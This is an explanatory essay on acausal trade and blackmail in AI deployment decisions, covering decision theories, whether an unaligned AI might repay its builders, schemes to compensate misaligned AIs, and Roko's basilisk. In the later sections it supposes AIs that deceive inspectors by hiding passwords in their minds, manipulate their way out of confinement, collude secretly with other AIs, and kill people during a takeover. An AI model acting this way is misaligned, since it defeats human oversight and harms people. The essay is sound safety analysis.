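# Acausal trade and blackmail in decisions about building advanced AI

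## The choice to deploy, and what each decision theory counts

Acausal trade is an exchange without communication, in which each party benefits the other because it predicts that the other does the same. Acausal blackmail is a threat from an agent that has never communicated with its target, and it works only because the target predicts it. Both ideas grew out of decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain of the outcome. Some writers on AI think these ideas bear on whether, when and how people should build advanced AI. In their view, a choice to switch on a powerful system can be evidence about what other agents choose, including agents too far away for any signal from Earth ever to reach them.

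Suppose a developer has built a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and can deploy it now or wait. The AI may be aligned, meaning that its goals are the ones its builders intended, or misaligned. Deploying is worth 100 if the AI is aligned and 0 if it isn't, while waiting is worth 75 either way. The developer puts the probability that the AI is aligned at 0.8. Deploying then has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80, which is higher than the 75 from waiting, so she should deploy. She should wait only if her probability that the AI is aligned falls below 0.75.

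The decision theories discussed here agree on what a developer should do if nobody predicts her choice or reasons in parallel with her. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) explain in *Functional Decision Theory* that the theories give the same recommendation whenever an act correlates only with things it causes. The theories can disagree when another agent's choice tends to match hers and she hasn't caused the match.

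### Effects and news

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act whose effects are best in expectation, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act that would be the best news, counting what it indicates about others' choices as well as what it causes. Each theory scores an act by averaging the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. They part ways over which probabilities to use:

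CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

EDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is the act, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, and U(o) is the utility of an outcome. P(o | a) is the ordinary conditional probability that *o* occurs given that the agent does *a*. The do(a) in the causal formula is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention, which sets the act to *a* from outside. Whatever lies causally downstream of the act changes accordingly, and everything else stays as it was. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) defines the two theories in much this way but stresses that the probabilities belong to the agent's own model of the world and may be wrong, a point other authors tend to blur.

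An act that makes an outcome more likely is usually also evidence for that outcome. A student who studies for an exam makes a pass more likely and also gives herself evidence that she'll pass. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the standard example of an act that is evidence for something it doesn't cause. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that she would take only that box.

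An EDT agent takes one box, because her expected winnings are $990,000 given that she takes one and $11,000 given that she takes both. The chance that the opaque box is full is 0.99 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. A CDT agent takes both boxes. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, so her choice can't change the probability *p* that it is full, and whatever *p* is, she gets $1,000 more by taking both. She will also almost certainly find the opaque box empty. Defenders of CDT accept this and reply that the set-up rewards irrational people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes their attitude as a preference for acts that produce good outcomes over acts that are merely signs of them.

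Newcomb's problem doesn't require a good predictor. If the predictor's accuracy is *r*, an EDT agent values one-boxing at r × 1,000,000 and two-boxing at (1 − r) × 1,000,000 + 1,000, so she takes one box whenever *r* exceeds 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin flip. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that the problem could quite plausibly arise in the real world.

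The same structure can arise without a predictor. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her exact psychological double sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, both get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. A CDT agent reasons that her choice can't affect her twin's and that defecting pays $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons identically, so both defect and get $1,000 each. An EDT agent cooperates, since her cooperating is excellent evidence that her twin cooperates too. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem with the twin's choice in place of the contents of the box.

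The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called cooperation on these grounds superrationality. A superrational player assumes that the others, being rational and in the same position, will choose the same strategy she does, so she picks the one that does best when everyone uses it. Players who share a strategy can still act differently if the strategy involves chance. In one of Hofstadter's games, twenty players who can't communicate may each ask for a billion dollars, and a player gets the money only if no one else asks. If everyone asks or no one does, nobody gets anything. The best shared strategy is for each player to ask with probability one in twenty, which gives about a 38% chance that exactly one does.

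### Procedures and policies

EDT counts every correlation, and some correlations look like bad reasons to act. Suppose that a lesion makes people love smoking and, separately, gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Anyone who wants to smoke in this imaginary world may as well. Yet smoking would be bad news, because smokers are likelier to have the lesion, and so a simple EDT agent gives up a pleasure that costs her nothing. (Some defenders of EDT reply that an agent who has already noticed her craving learns nothing further about her lesion from lighting up, but on Yudkowsky and Soares' account versions of EDT built on that reply also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.)

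Functional decision theory (FDT) is meant to let an agent win the million dollars without having to give up smoking. An FDT agent chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and her predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both display 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. If the sum were different, both displays would be different. In the same way, the predictor's forecast depends on what the agent's reasoning concludes, because the predictor has a model of that reasoning. A lesion has no such model, so FDT doesn't treat it as depending on her choice. An FDT agent therefore takes one box, cooperates with her twin, and smokes.

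Updateless decision theory (UDT) tells an agent to follow the policy, or full plan of what to do given each possible observation, that looked best before she learned which situation she is in. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) illustrates this with a bet that the agent has already lost. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks her for $100. On tails, it pays her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid the $100 on heads. When the coin lands heads, a CDT or EDT agent keeps her money because paying now gets her nothing, although she would have seen the value of agreeing to pay if asked before the toss, as the online reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* notes. A UDT agent pays, because before the toss a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950.

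FDT and UDT overlap heavily. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes FDT as CDT with two changes: the agent selects a rule for deciding without first taking her observations into account, and she treats logical consequences of that rule as if they were effects. The paper also points out that nobody has defined either theory formally. A CDT agent can in principle learn what causes what by experiment, but there is no comparable method for finding out what else would change if a piece of reasoning had come out differently. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

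EDT, FDT and UDT are all *acausal* in the relevant sense, because an agent who follows any of them can take non-causal links between choices into account. It is still disputed which of them, if any, is correct.

### A second civilization

Now give the developer company. Far away there is a second civilization with a superintelligence of its own and the same decision to make. Neither side can send the other a signal before both have chosen. If the other civilization deploys, the developer's side loses 10 in expectation, perhaps because a misaligned AI from over there would one day take resources that humans could have used. If the developer deploys, the other side loses 10 likewise. Her expected values are then:

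| | Other civilization waits | Other civilization deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 75 | 65 |
| Developer deploys | 80 | 70 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by deploying, no matter what the other does, but both would do better if both waited (75 each) than if both deployed (70 each). Subtracting 65 from every entry and dividing by 5 gives the textbook table that *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses, with 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone.

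A CDT developer deploys. If the other civilization deploys with probability *q*, she expects 80 − 10*q* from deploying and 75 − 10*q* from waiting. Her choice doesn't affect *q*, so deploying is better by 5, as it was when she was alone.

An EDT developer uses the value of *q* conditional on her own choice. Suppose the two civilizations reason alike, and the other one deploys with probability 0.9 if she deploys and 0.1 if she waits. Deploying now scores 80 − 10 × 0.9 = 71 and waiting scores 75 − 10 × 0.1 = 74, so she waits.

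How much similarity does this take? Write q₁ for the probability that the other civilization deploys if the developer does, and q₀ for the probability that it deploys if she waits. Deploying beats waiting by

(80 − 10q₁) − (75 − 10q₀) = 5 − 10(q₁ − q₀).

The *dependence* between the two choices, q₁ − q₀, is how much more likely the other agent is to choose an option if she chooses it than if she does not. It ranges from 0, where her choice is no evidence about the other's, to 1, where the two always match. An EDT developer waits when dependence exceeds 0.5, and in the example it is 0.8.

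The threshold is the developer's private gain from deploying, 5, divided by the harm she would suffer from the other's deployment, 10, which gives 0.5. In Newcomb's problem the corresponding ratio is $1,000 to $1,000,000, or 0.001, which is why such a weak predictor is enough there. If the harm to the developer were 100, any dependence above 0.05 would be enough to make her wait, but if it were less than 5, even complete dependence would not be. She may also doubt that the second civilization exists, and her doubt proportionally reduces the expected harm that her waiting is evidence against. With dependence at 0.8, that harm is 10 × 0.8 = 8 if the civilization certainly exists, so she should wait only if she thinks its existence more than 5/8, or 62.5%, likely.

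Without the second civilization, the developer needed to be 75% confident that her AI was aligned before deploying it. With the second civilization and a dependence of 0.8, an EDT developer needs to be 83% confident, and even perfect dependence raises the threshold only to 85%. On these numbers, the acausal consideration makes deployment harder to justify, but a sufficiently safe AI can still meet the threshold.

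An FDT developer first asks why the two choices match. If they match because the same reasoning about the same problem goes on in both places, she counts all of the dependence, gets 71 and 74, and waits. If they match because competition between companies pushes both civilizations toward early deployment, whatever anyone concludes about the merits, the correlation resembles the lesion and she ignores it. If half of the 0.8 comes from shared reasoning and half from shared pressures, she counts 0.4, which is below the threshold, and deploys.

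UDT agrees with FDT here, and both also differ from EDT in how they treat an observation. Suppose the other civilization chooses first and the developer can see what it did. It waits only if it predicts that she would wait upon seeing it wait, and its predictions are 90% accurate. She looks, and it has waited. For an EDT developer the matter is now simple: the other side's choice is known, deploying is worth 80 and waiting 75, so she deploys. A UDT developer compares policies. If her policy is always to deploy, the other civilization will probably foresee it and deploy too, and she can expect 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 80 = 71. If her policy is to wait upon seeing it wait and otherwise to deploy, she can expect 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 70 = 74.5. She waits, and forgoes 5 points that are sitting in front of her. (An FDT developer does so too.)

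All these numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows what a superintelligence is worth, and the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 are especially hard to estimate. MacDermott and colleagues observe that an EDT agent could in principle estimate such probabilities by recording what similar agents did when they faced the same decision, but no one has a record of civilizations deciding whether to deploy superintelligence. A real developer would have to base its estimate of the dependence on an argument about how similar minds reason, and a developer who distrusts that argument could reasonably choose a much lower number than one who finds it persuasive.

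### Where the counterparts might be

Why would anyone think there is a second civilization, or anything else, whose choices go along with ours? There are several quite different answers.

One is that the universe may be very large. Light has had time to reach us from only a limited region, and there could be vastly more beyond it. If the universe goes on far enough, with the same physics and varied enough starting conditions, civilizations much like ours arise many times, and some of them contain a developer facing much the same decision. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that two species could independently develop and adopt the same decision theory, just as humans and aliens could each discover arithmetic, without any causal explanation of the agreement. Dai goes much further, suggesting that a general decision theory should by default allow for the physicist Max Tegmark's Level IV multiverse,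 in which every mathematical structure also exists physically. The simpler arguments don't need a multiverse that large, though some of them do add up the evidence that one choice provides about a great many distant agents.

The developer would have closer counterparts under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which is contested. On this interpretation, the universe continually divides into branches, and each branch contains its own continuation of the people who were there before. A branch that separated last month contains a developer with nearly the same memories, evidence and habits of thought. Dependence between the two developers' decisions should be high, at least where those decisions are based on considerations they share.

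However, high dependence gives the developer a reason to wait only if she also loses something when her counterpart deploys. Branches that have separated can't in practice affect each other, and neither can civilizations too distant for their AIs ever to meet. In those cases the 10 points have to come from the developer's values, because she cares what happens to people she can never encounter. Such concern isn't odd, since people grieve over disasters in countries they'll never visit and over cruelties committed centuries ago. But a developer who cares only about her own world suffers no harm from what happens in a sealed-off one, so even high dependence gives her no reason to wait.

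A third possibility is that someone runs a detailed simulation of the developer to see what she does. If the simulation is good enough, the simulated developer can't tell that she is in one. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovařík et al., 2024) contrasts superrational cooperation, which rests on a direct non-causal link between two choices, with cooperation among players who simulate each other before they act. A player who may be simulated has to consider that she may be inside the simulation now. If she is, her opponent is observing her, and her choice can causally affect what the opponent does in the real world. A CDT agent therefore also has a reason to cooperate, provided she assigns some probability to being in a simulation.

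Finally, the counterpart might be an AI that doesn't exist yet. A superintelligence built decades from now could study the records that today's developers leave behind and work out how they reasoned. This requires no exotic physics and no resemblance between a developer and the AI, because prediction connects them. Part of the connection is also causal, since the records are effects of what the developer did, and a CDT agent counts them like any other effects. The AI's influence on the developer is acausal, because its readiness to reward or punish can affect her only if she predicts it before the AI exists. It is far from obvious that she could do this at all reliably, since the AI would be much better at modelling her than she is at modelling it.

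### Offers and threats

Some of these counterparts would be partners and others extortionists. The difference depends on a baseline, which is what the counterpart would have done if it had no hope of influencing anyone. An offer leaves its target better off than she would be under the baseline if she accepts, and no worse off if she declines. A threat leaves her worse off than the baseline if she refuses, and usually somewhat worse off if she gives in.

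In the deployment example, each civilization would deploy if it took no account of the other, so the developer's baseline is 70. "We wait if you wait" is an offer because she gets 75 if she accepts and stays at 70 if she doesn't. If the other civilization instead had no use for its AI and would ordinarily wait, her baseline would be 80. But it might be prepared to deploy anyway, even though this would leave it worse off, unless she did it a service that lowered her payoff by 6. She would then get 74 if she gave in and 70 if she refused and it deployed. Giving in would be better for her than being punished, but both would leave her below the 80 she would have had if she had never been targeted.

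Soares and Fallenstein describe a case of this kind in which the parties do communicate. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost him and a wealthy AI trading agent at least $150 million each, unless the agent wires him $100 million within a day. He can predict the agent perfectly, and he will release the virus only if he is quite sure the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher predicts this, so he releases the virus. An agent that would refuse never receives the demand. UDT evaluates whole policies in advance, so it favours refusal.

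CDT gives a different answer when the threat is purely acausal, with no message or wire transfer. The other party acts on its prediction of the developer, and nothing she does can change that prediction, so a CDT developer has no reason to comply. She turns down every acausal offer for the same reason. An EDT developer is open to the offers, but she may also give in to threats, because learning that she had complied would be good news about what the other party will do. FDT and UDT look more promising because a developer who follows either can adopt a policy of accepting offers and refusing threats. The policy protects her only from parties that drop their plan because they foresee her refusal, not from those that punish regardless.

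The baseline is the weak point in this reasoning. Suppose one civilization deploys its AI because it expects to benefit, and another has made itself willing to deploy so that others will make concessions to stop it. They look the same from a distance, and both would wait if the developer did what they wanted. Conceding to the first is trade, while conceding to the second rewards extortion and invites more of it. The developer can't observe either civilization, so she has to guess at its motives to decide which kind she is dealing with.

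## Building an AI in the hope that it returns the favour

The counterpart closest to a developer is the AI she is about to build. Suppose she can't align it, and must choose whether to build it anyway, knowing it will be powerful enough to do what it likes with her and everybody else. Some people have thought that she might still hope for decent treatment. If the AI follows FDT or UDT, it may reason that she built it only because she predicted that it would repay her, and so repay her by leaving humanity a few stars while it takes most of the universe.

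The developer and the AI play this game once. The developer moves first, the AI sees what she did, and nobody can punish the AI afterwards. A CDT AI has no reason to repay her unless it happens to care about humans. An EDT AI has no reason either, because it already knows that she built it when it chooses.

Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, a driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and offers her a ride to the city if she will pay him $1,000 when they arrive. He can't enforce the promise, but he can tell with 99% accuracy whether she means to keep it. Once in the city, a CDT or EDT traveller would keep her money because she is already safe. The driver foresees this and leaves her in the desert. A UDT traveller would pay, so she gets the ride.

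The AI is in the traveller's position. Its ride is being built, and its $1,000 is whatever it gives up by treating humans well. The developer is the driver, and she doesn't need an acausal theory to play her part. Building the AI is an ordinary cause of what the AI goes on to do, so a CDT developer would build it if she were confident enough that it would repay her. Only the AI has to give weight to something that its choice can't affect. (Whether an AI trained like today's models would reason that way is a further question.)

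Even a UDT traveller pays only because the driver can tell whether she will. If she knew that he picked up everyone he passed, she would keep her $1,000, because her policy would not affect whether she got a ride.

### From "Smart Losers" to the cooperate-rock

Wei Dai traces the hope of repayment to a 2009 argument with Yudkowsky in the comments under *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Yudkowsky wanted him to retract "Smart Losers", an article on how intelligence can be a handicap. For example, players might meet in many prisoner's dilemmas, some public and some private, where only the smart players can work out which rounds are private. A smart player would defect in the private rounds because her reputation wouldn't suffer. The others would learn to expect this and stop cooperating with anyone they knew to be smart.

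Yudkowsky replied that smart players who reasoned well wouldn't defect. He argued that less intelligent players can foresee what a smart player will conclude, even if they can't tell which rounds are private, so smart players would make sure to conclude that they should cooperate. Dai answered that many players during the evolution of intelligence couldn't simulate smart players at all. Their choices were logically independent of a smart player's conclusions, so a smart player should defect against them. Yudkowsky responded that whenever Dai concluded that smart players defect, Dai was running a small simulation of the wrong kind of smart player, a CDT agent. Taken at face value, this suggests that a human with the right theory could predict a much smarter agent well enough to gain its cooperation.

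*Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (Soares, 2022) argues against the belief that agents who follow FDT, UDT or a similar theory are friendly by nature. Soares imagines a variant of Newcomb's problem in which a being called Omicron fills both boxes whatever it expects the agent to do. An FDT agent takes both boxes here, because she takes one box in the original problem only if the predictor's action depends on hers. She also defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, since the rock's move doesn't depend on hers.

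In some populations, though, an FDT agent does best by cooperating even with such a rock. Suppose one opponent in ten is a rock, the other nine are agents who cooperate only with someone who would cooperate even with the rock, and she doesn't know which opponents she will meet. Her best choice in one encounter depends on the whole range of encounters she expects, so she cooperates with the rock as well. But she is still calculating her own advantage, and she would stop cooperating with rocks if too few of the others cared how she treated them.

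Humans who build a misaligned AI because they can't stop themselves, or because a competitor is close behind, give it no reason to return the favour. The standard example is the paperclipper, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its builders would make it whether or not it repaid anyone, and it can make more paperclips if it doesn't. Soares expects humans to build a misaligned AI in this way by default, well before anyone gets as far as bargaining.

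About fifteen years after the argument over "Smart Losers", Dai commented on the essay, saying that Yudkowsky, who had helped edit it, once held something like the view it attacks. Applied to AI, Dai wrote, the 2009 position implies that if alignment is unsolvable, humans should "cooperate" by building an unaligned superintelligence, which should "cooperate" by treating them well. Yudkowsky doubted that he had ever called such agents friendly to each other, and said that they coordinate well with each other but not so well with us. He explained that by less intelligent players he had meant players who can't work out which rounds are private but can otherwise simulate their opponents faithfully, and that humans fall far short of that. He said he hadn't realised they were discussing humans, and apologised for the possible misunderstanding. Dai pointed out that Yudkowsky had been talking about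 Dai's own reasoning at the time, and that "Smart Losers" mentions humans in its first paragraph.

A third participant objected to treating the creation of a superintelligence as a prisoner's dilemma, because humanity can't at present make its decision to build an AI conditional on how the AI would behave. The AI would therefore face a player whose move didn't depend on its own. Dai, who called the matter a historical footnote, replied that players in a prisoner's dilemma normally can't condition on each other's strategies, and that Yudkowsky's innovation was to suggest that they could do it by simulation or inference. Dai is right about the definition, but he also thinks Yudkowsky was too optimistic in 2009 about how well people could make such predictions, so he offers no support for building an unaligned AI and hoping that it returns the favour.

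### How much repayment a prediction can buy

The accuracy that humans would need depends on how much they want back. Let *B* be the value to the AI of existing and keeping everything, and let *c* be what it would cost the AI to treat humans well. If nobody builds it, it gets 0. A UDT AI compares the two policies as they looked before anyone had decided whether to build it, and it reciprocates only if

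P(build if it would reciprocate) × (B − c) > P(build if it would not) × B.

The gap between the two probabilities is the dependence of the developer's choice on the AI's. Suppose *B* is 100 and the probability on the right is 0.9, because competition gets almost any AI built. The requirements are then:

| Cost to the AI, *c* | P(build if it would reciprocate) must exceed | Dependence must exceed |
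|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (a millionth of *B*) | 0.9000009 | 0.0000009 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 0.947 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 1 (impossible) | 0.1 (impossible) |
| 50 | 1.8 (impossible) | 0.9 (impossible) |

In general, *c*/*B* has to be less than 1 minus the ratio of the second probability to the first. To get half the universe, humans would have to be more than twice as likely to build an AI that would hand it over as one that wouldn't.

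Soares considers a developer who seems well placed to insist on half the universe. Her paperclipper is locked in a computer and only she can release it, so without her it gets nothing. He thinks that in reality it would hack or manipulate its way past her, or that an institution under competitive pressure would make the decision for her. In his example, neither happens. She examines the AI, doesn't fully understand it, and guesses that it has a 50% chance of giving her half the universe. That is a quarter of the universe in expectation, which is more than she hopes to get from the next AI someone builds, so she lets it out.

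Her estimate can't be right, because she can't tell an AI that intends to betray her from one that doesn't, and she would let either out. Any AI in this position is therefore equally likely to be let out whatever it intends, and it gets twice as many paperclips by betraying her. If it reasons well, the chance that it returns the favour is close to zero.

Better inspection would help, but an AI that doesn't intend to return the favour has an interest in defeating it. Such an AI has even more reason to make its mind look easy to read than a cooperative AI has to make its mind easy to read. Soares describes an AI that hides a password in a part of its mind too obscure for humans to understand, and that cooperates only with agents able to read it. Alien superintelligences can read it, so the AI can cooperate with them while cheating the humans. The developer also has to predict a mind that doesn't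 exist yet, since the AI will decide whether to return the favour only after it has improved itself beyond anything she has examined.

A developer whose tests are imperfect can still get something in return. If her tests passed every AI that would return the favour and caught one in ten of those that wouldn't, their probabilities of being built would be 1 and 0.9, and a UDT AI would find it worthwhile to give up anything less than a tenth of what it had. Soares writes as though a developer who is guessing gets nothing, which holds only if her guess is no better than chance. But a superintelligence would do its best to pass the tests, and it would be risky for a developer to count on catching even one in ten.

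She may also face competition from another AI. One commenter on Soares's essay imagines that her AI wants paperclips, that an AI another laboratory will soon release wants staples, and that she demands half the universe for human values. If her AI accepts, it gets half and the staple-maker gets nothing. Her AI could instead refuse and stay locked up, on the understanding that the staple-maker will turn three-quarters of the universe into paperclips and the rest into staples. Both AIs prefer this to her offer, and the humans get nothing. The scheme depends on each AI being able to predict the other, which would be easier if the laboratories built them in similar ways. It also depends on the second laboratory releasing its AI regardless, so it would fail if every laboratory held out for the same terms.

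Even an AI that meant to keep its word would have to know what it had promised. Soares points out that even if humans simply wanted diamonds, the developer would need to find the AI's concept of a diamond and check that the promise refers to it. What humans actually want is much harder to specify. The same commenter thinks this is less of a problem than it looks, because an AI that needed the developer's consent would have strong reason to work out what she wanted and explain the terms to her. The developer would still have to tell a true explanation from a persuasive false one.

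Soares's last argument is that anyone able to make this bargain wouldn't need it. If the developer could check that a paperclipper would keep a complicated promise to do good, she could presumably check that another AI would do good without any promise. She could keep the paperclipper in storage until it wrote the code for an AI that she could see would spend 99.9% of the universe on human values and 0.1% on paperclips. If it refused, she could try a different paperclipper. The commenter replied that all the AIs she might create would do better with a policy of refusing such a small share, much as people reject insulting splits of a sum of money even when that leaves them with nothing. That policy might force her to offer more, but it doesn't give her a reason to release an AI she can't check. Soares thinks it likely, but isn't certain, that understanding an AI well enough to trade with it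 would amount to knowing how to build an aligned one.

### A very small share

Another commenter on Soares's essay accepts what it says about large shares of the universe but thinks it fails to address the more important claim about small ones. People who expect some generosity from a misaligned AI may think only that it is somewhat likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources, rather than half, on what existing humans want. A millionth of the reachable universe would be vastly more than humanity has now.

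The inequality gives this reply some support. With the numbers above, giving away a millionth is worthwhile for an AI if humans are 0.9000009 likely to build an AI that would do so and 0.9 likely to build one that wouldn't. Developers test their systems and sometimes hold them back, so their decisions are probably at least slightly related to how an AI would later behave. It also matters how the AI itself sees this dependence. A third commenter suspects that some agents would see their choices as linked only to those of near-exact copies, while others would see a link with almost anything that reasoned a little like them, and that either attitude could be stable. An AI with the second attitude might find the tiny amount of dependence it needs, although the commenter doubts that humans could use this to steer it towards anything good.

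But the developer's decision has to depend on the payment itself. A developer who could foresee that an AI would seize the universe and leave humans a millionth of it would probably not build it, so offering a millionth wouldn't improve its chances of existing. The offer would help only if the developer was sure that somebody would build a misaligned AI anyway and was choosing among such AIs. Being willing to pay could also make an AI less likely to be built. This would happen if an AI that would pay were more candid about its goals than one that wouldn't, and its candour alarmed the people testing it. Even a small payment would then not be worth making.

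An AI might leave humans a tiny share of its resources for reasons other than gratitude for being built. It might care about them slightly, or humans in worlds where alignment succeeded might offer it something in exchange.

A tiny share also would not guarantee that most people survived. The commenter who defends the idea warns that a misaligned AI might still kill a huge number of people, in a conflict with humans or because competition with other misaligned AIs forced it to hurry. The commenter thinks it reasonably likely that such a takeover would kill hundreds of millions of people, and that the AI would then round up most of the survivors and let them choose between being frozen and being killed.

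An AI might have to give up far more to spare people during a takeover than to provide for them later. Suppose that killing most of humanity would raise its chance of keeping control by two percentage points. By holding back, it would give up 2 out of 100, and it would need a dependence of more than 0.018 to justify this, about twenty thousand times what it needs to justify giving up the millionth. An AI could rationally leave the survivors a galaxy yet decide that sparing more people wasn't worth the risk. The two-point figure is invented, but the real one would have to be extremely small for the two kinds of generosity to require the same sacrifice.

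### Promising to pay AIs that cooperate

Humans can also offer an AI a deal openly, while it is still too weak to take over. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes that humans promise large rewards to misaligned AIs that cooperate when defecting would have helped other AIs seize power. Humans would deliver the rewards, in whatever form the AI wanted, after they had solved alignment and grown rich enough to find out easily which AIs had cooperated. An AI that admitted it was misaligned would get a smaller reward immediately, such as computing time in a secure environment.

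This reverses the roles in Parfit's hitchhiker. The AI now provides the ride, and humans have to reward it once they are safe. The AI has a lot of evidence about whether they will, since it can read what they have written and see whether they have rewarded earlier AIs that confessed. It also doesn't have to follow an acausal decision theory to cooperate, because cooperating causes the humans to reward it.

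The proposal gives a condition for when this works. An AI cooperates if

U(compensation) × P(humans win) > [U(takeover) − U(compensation)] × P(its defection makes humans lose),

where P(humans win) is best read as their chance of winning even if this AI defects. Say the AI values a takeover at 100 and the compensation at 10, and thinks humans have an 85% chance of winning if it cooperates and 80% if it defects. The left side is 10 × 0.8 = 8 and the right side is 90 × 0.05 = 4.5, so it cooperates.

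An EDT AI might defect instead, because it could take its own defection as evidence that many similar AIs will defect. If it put the humans' chance at 60% given its own defection, the left side would fall to 6 and the right side would rise to 90 × 0.25 = 22.5. The proposal therefore suggests making different AIs' choices less correlated and making certain AIs less likely to use an acausal theory at all. A developer hoping for gratitude from a superintelligence needs it to reason acausally, but a developer offering a weaker AI a reward may be better off if it doesn't.

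The proposal recommends training AIs to cooperate wherever developers can detect the relevant behaviour in time, but they may not notice some defections until it is too late to train them away. They also cannot safely reward confessions during training, because an AI would learn to call itself misaligned whether or not it was. A promise of later payment avoids both problems, provided the AI believes it.

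Humans who had already won might not want to spend anything on paperclips. Under the proposal, humans would make their promise more credible beforehand by writing it where AIs will come across it, setting money aside, and paying the first AIs that confess. Paying would also take only a small share of the resources of a civilization with many stars. A more capable AI would be harder to win over, because it might reach a secret agreement with other AIs or find their intentions easier to read than ours. The proposal includes a guess that the scheme is 100 to 1,000 times less important than alignment work.

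Anthropic made a more limited promise in November 2025. It said it would keep the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, but it didn't commit to acting on those preferences. The promise applies however a model has behaved, so it doesn't reward cooperation in particular. It may make a reward possible later, since people with better tools could examine the stored weights to learn whether the model had cooperated, and could run it again to reward it.

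## Roko's basilisk: a threat against people who do not help build AI

Roko's basilisk is the best-known argument that an AI might, before it exists, threaten people who don't help build it. A user called Roko posted it in July 2010 on LessWrong, the online forum Yudkowsky founded. The argument is named after the legendary basilisk, which kills with a glance, because merely hearing it supposedly puts people in danger.

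### The argument

Roko imagined a benevolent superintelligence. About 150,000 people die every day, so an AI able to prevent most deaths would wish it had existed sooner. Once it exists, it cannot bring forward its own creation. But people who live earlier may foresee it, and some may wonder how it will treat those who knew what was at stake and did little. If they expect punishment, they will do more, so the AI has a reason to be the kind that punishes. Roko suggested that it might punish potential donors who knew about risks to human survival and gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them. He thought it would particularly target people who had considered this argument, because they would be best placed to predict the punishment.

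Later versions don't assume that the AI is benevolent. For example, an AI that wants only paperclips can also make more of them if it exists sooner or in more possible worlds. In *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a post online by April 2026, a worried LessWrong user defines the basilisk in roughly this way and adds that the AI might search old records for people who had thought about it and defied it, then torture simulations of them.

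The argument assumes that an AI with the right goals will come into existence and will be able to find out what people did or would have done. It also assumes that those people could predict the AI's policy well enough for the policy to affect them, and that the AI will carry out the punishment even though it will already exist by then.

### The post and the ban

Yudkowsky responded with an angry comment calling Roko an idiot. He wrote that people should not think about superintelligent blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive to carry out the blackmail, though he doubted that anyone foolish enough to try would know enough to do it. He then deleted the post and its discussion, and banned the topic from the forum for about five years.

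Yudkowsky later said on Reddit that he had been foolish to yell. He said he had never believed Roko's scenario, but feared that some unknown variant of it might work and saw no benefit to anyone in reading about it. But his 2010 comment had warned that Roko had potentially given superintelligences more reason to do terrible things, so some readers understandably concluded that the argument had frightened him. According to *Roko's basilisk*, an article on the critical website RationalWiki, he has also called removing the post a huge mistake.

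Because the topic was banned, outsiders wrote most of the explanations, and several errors spread. Roko argued against building the AI, but one of these errors is that he was trying to frighten people into building it. He was criticizing Yudkowsky's proposal to give an AI the goal of carrying out what humanity would want after fuller reflection, and he concluded that nobody should build a powerful AI that pursued this goal in a utilitarian way. When a commenter said that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the developers' gates, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side.

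Most of the forum's users who commented at the time rejected the argument, so it is also wrong to say that they accepted it. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a blog post from July 2026, repeats a claim from a 2014 article in the magazine Slate that Roko had driven several users to the point of breakdown. Roko's own post mentioned one person with terrible nightmares, who worked at the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation. Some people do find the idea distressing. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), a LessWrong moderator wrote that about once a month a new user arrived who was worried about the basilisk or something like it.

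### Why the AI would bother

Someone who believes that the AI will punish her doesn't need an unusual decision theory to be afraid. Her punishment would be an ordinary effect of her choice, because the AI would learn from the records that she hadn't helped. (If the AI could punish only a simulated copy of her, she would also have to care about the copy, or suspect that she was the copy.)

The acausal step is in the AI's reasoning. By the time the AI can punish anyone, people have already helped or failed to help, so punishing them uses resources without changing what they did.

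A CDT AI would therefore leave them alone. It might modify itself to become an agent that carries out its threats, because it sees the value of being one. But as a commenter quoted in *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* points out, it would expect this change to influence only choices that people had yet to make. It would have no reason to apply its threats to choices made in 2010.

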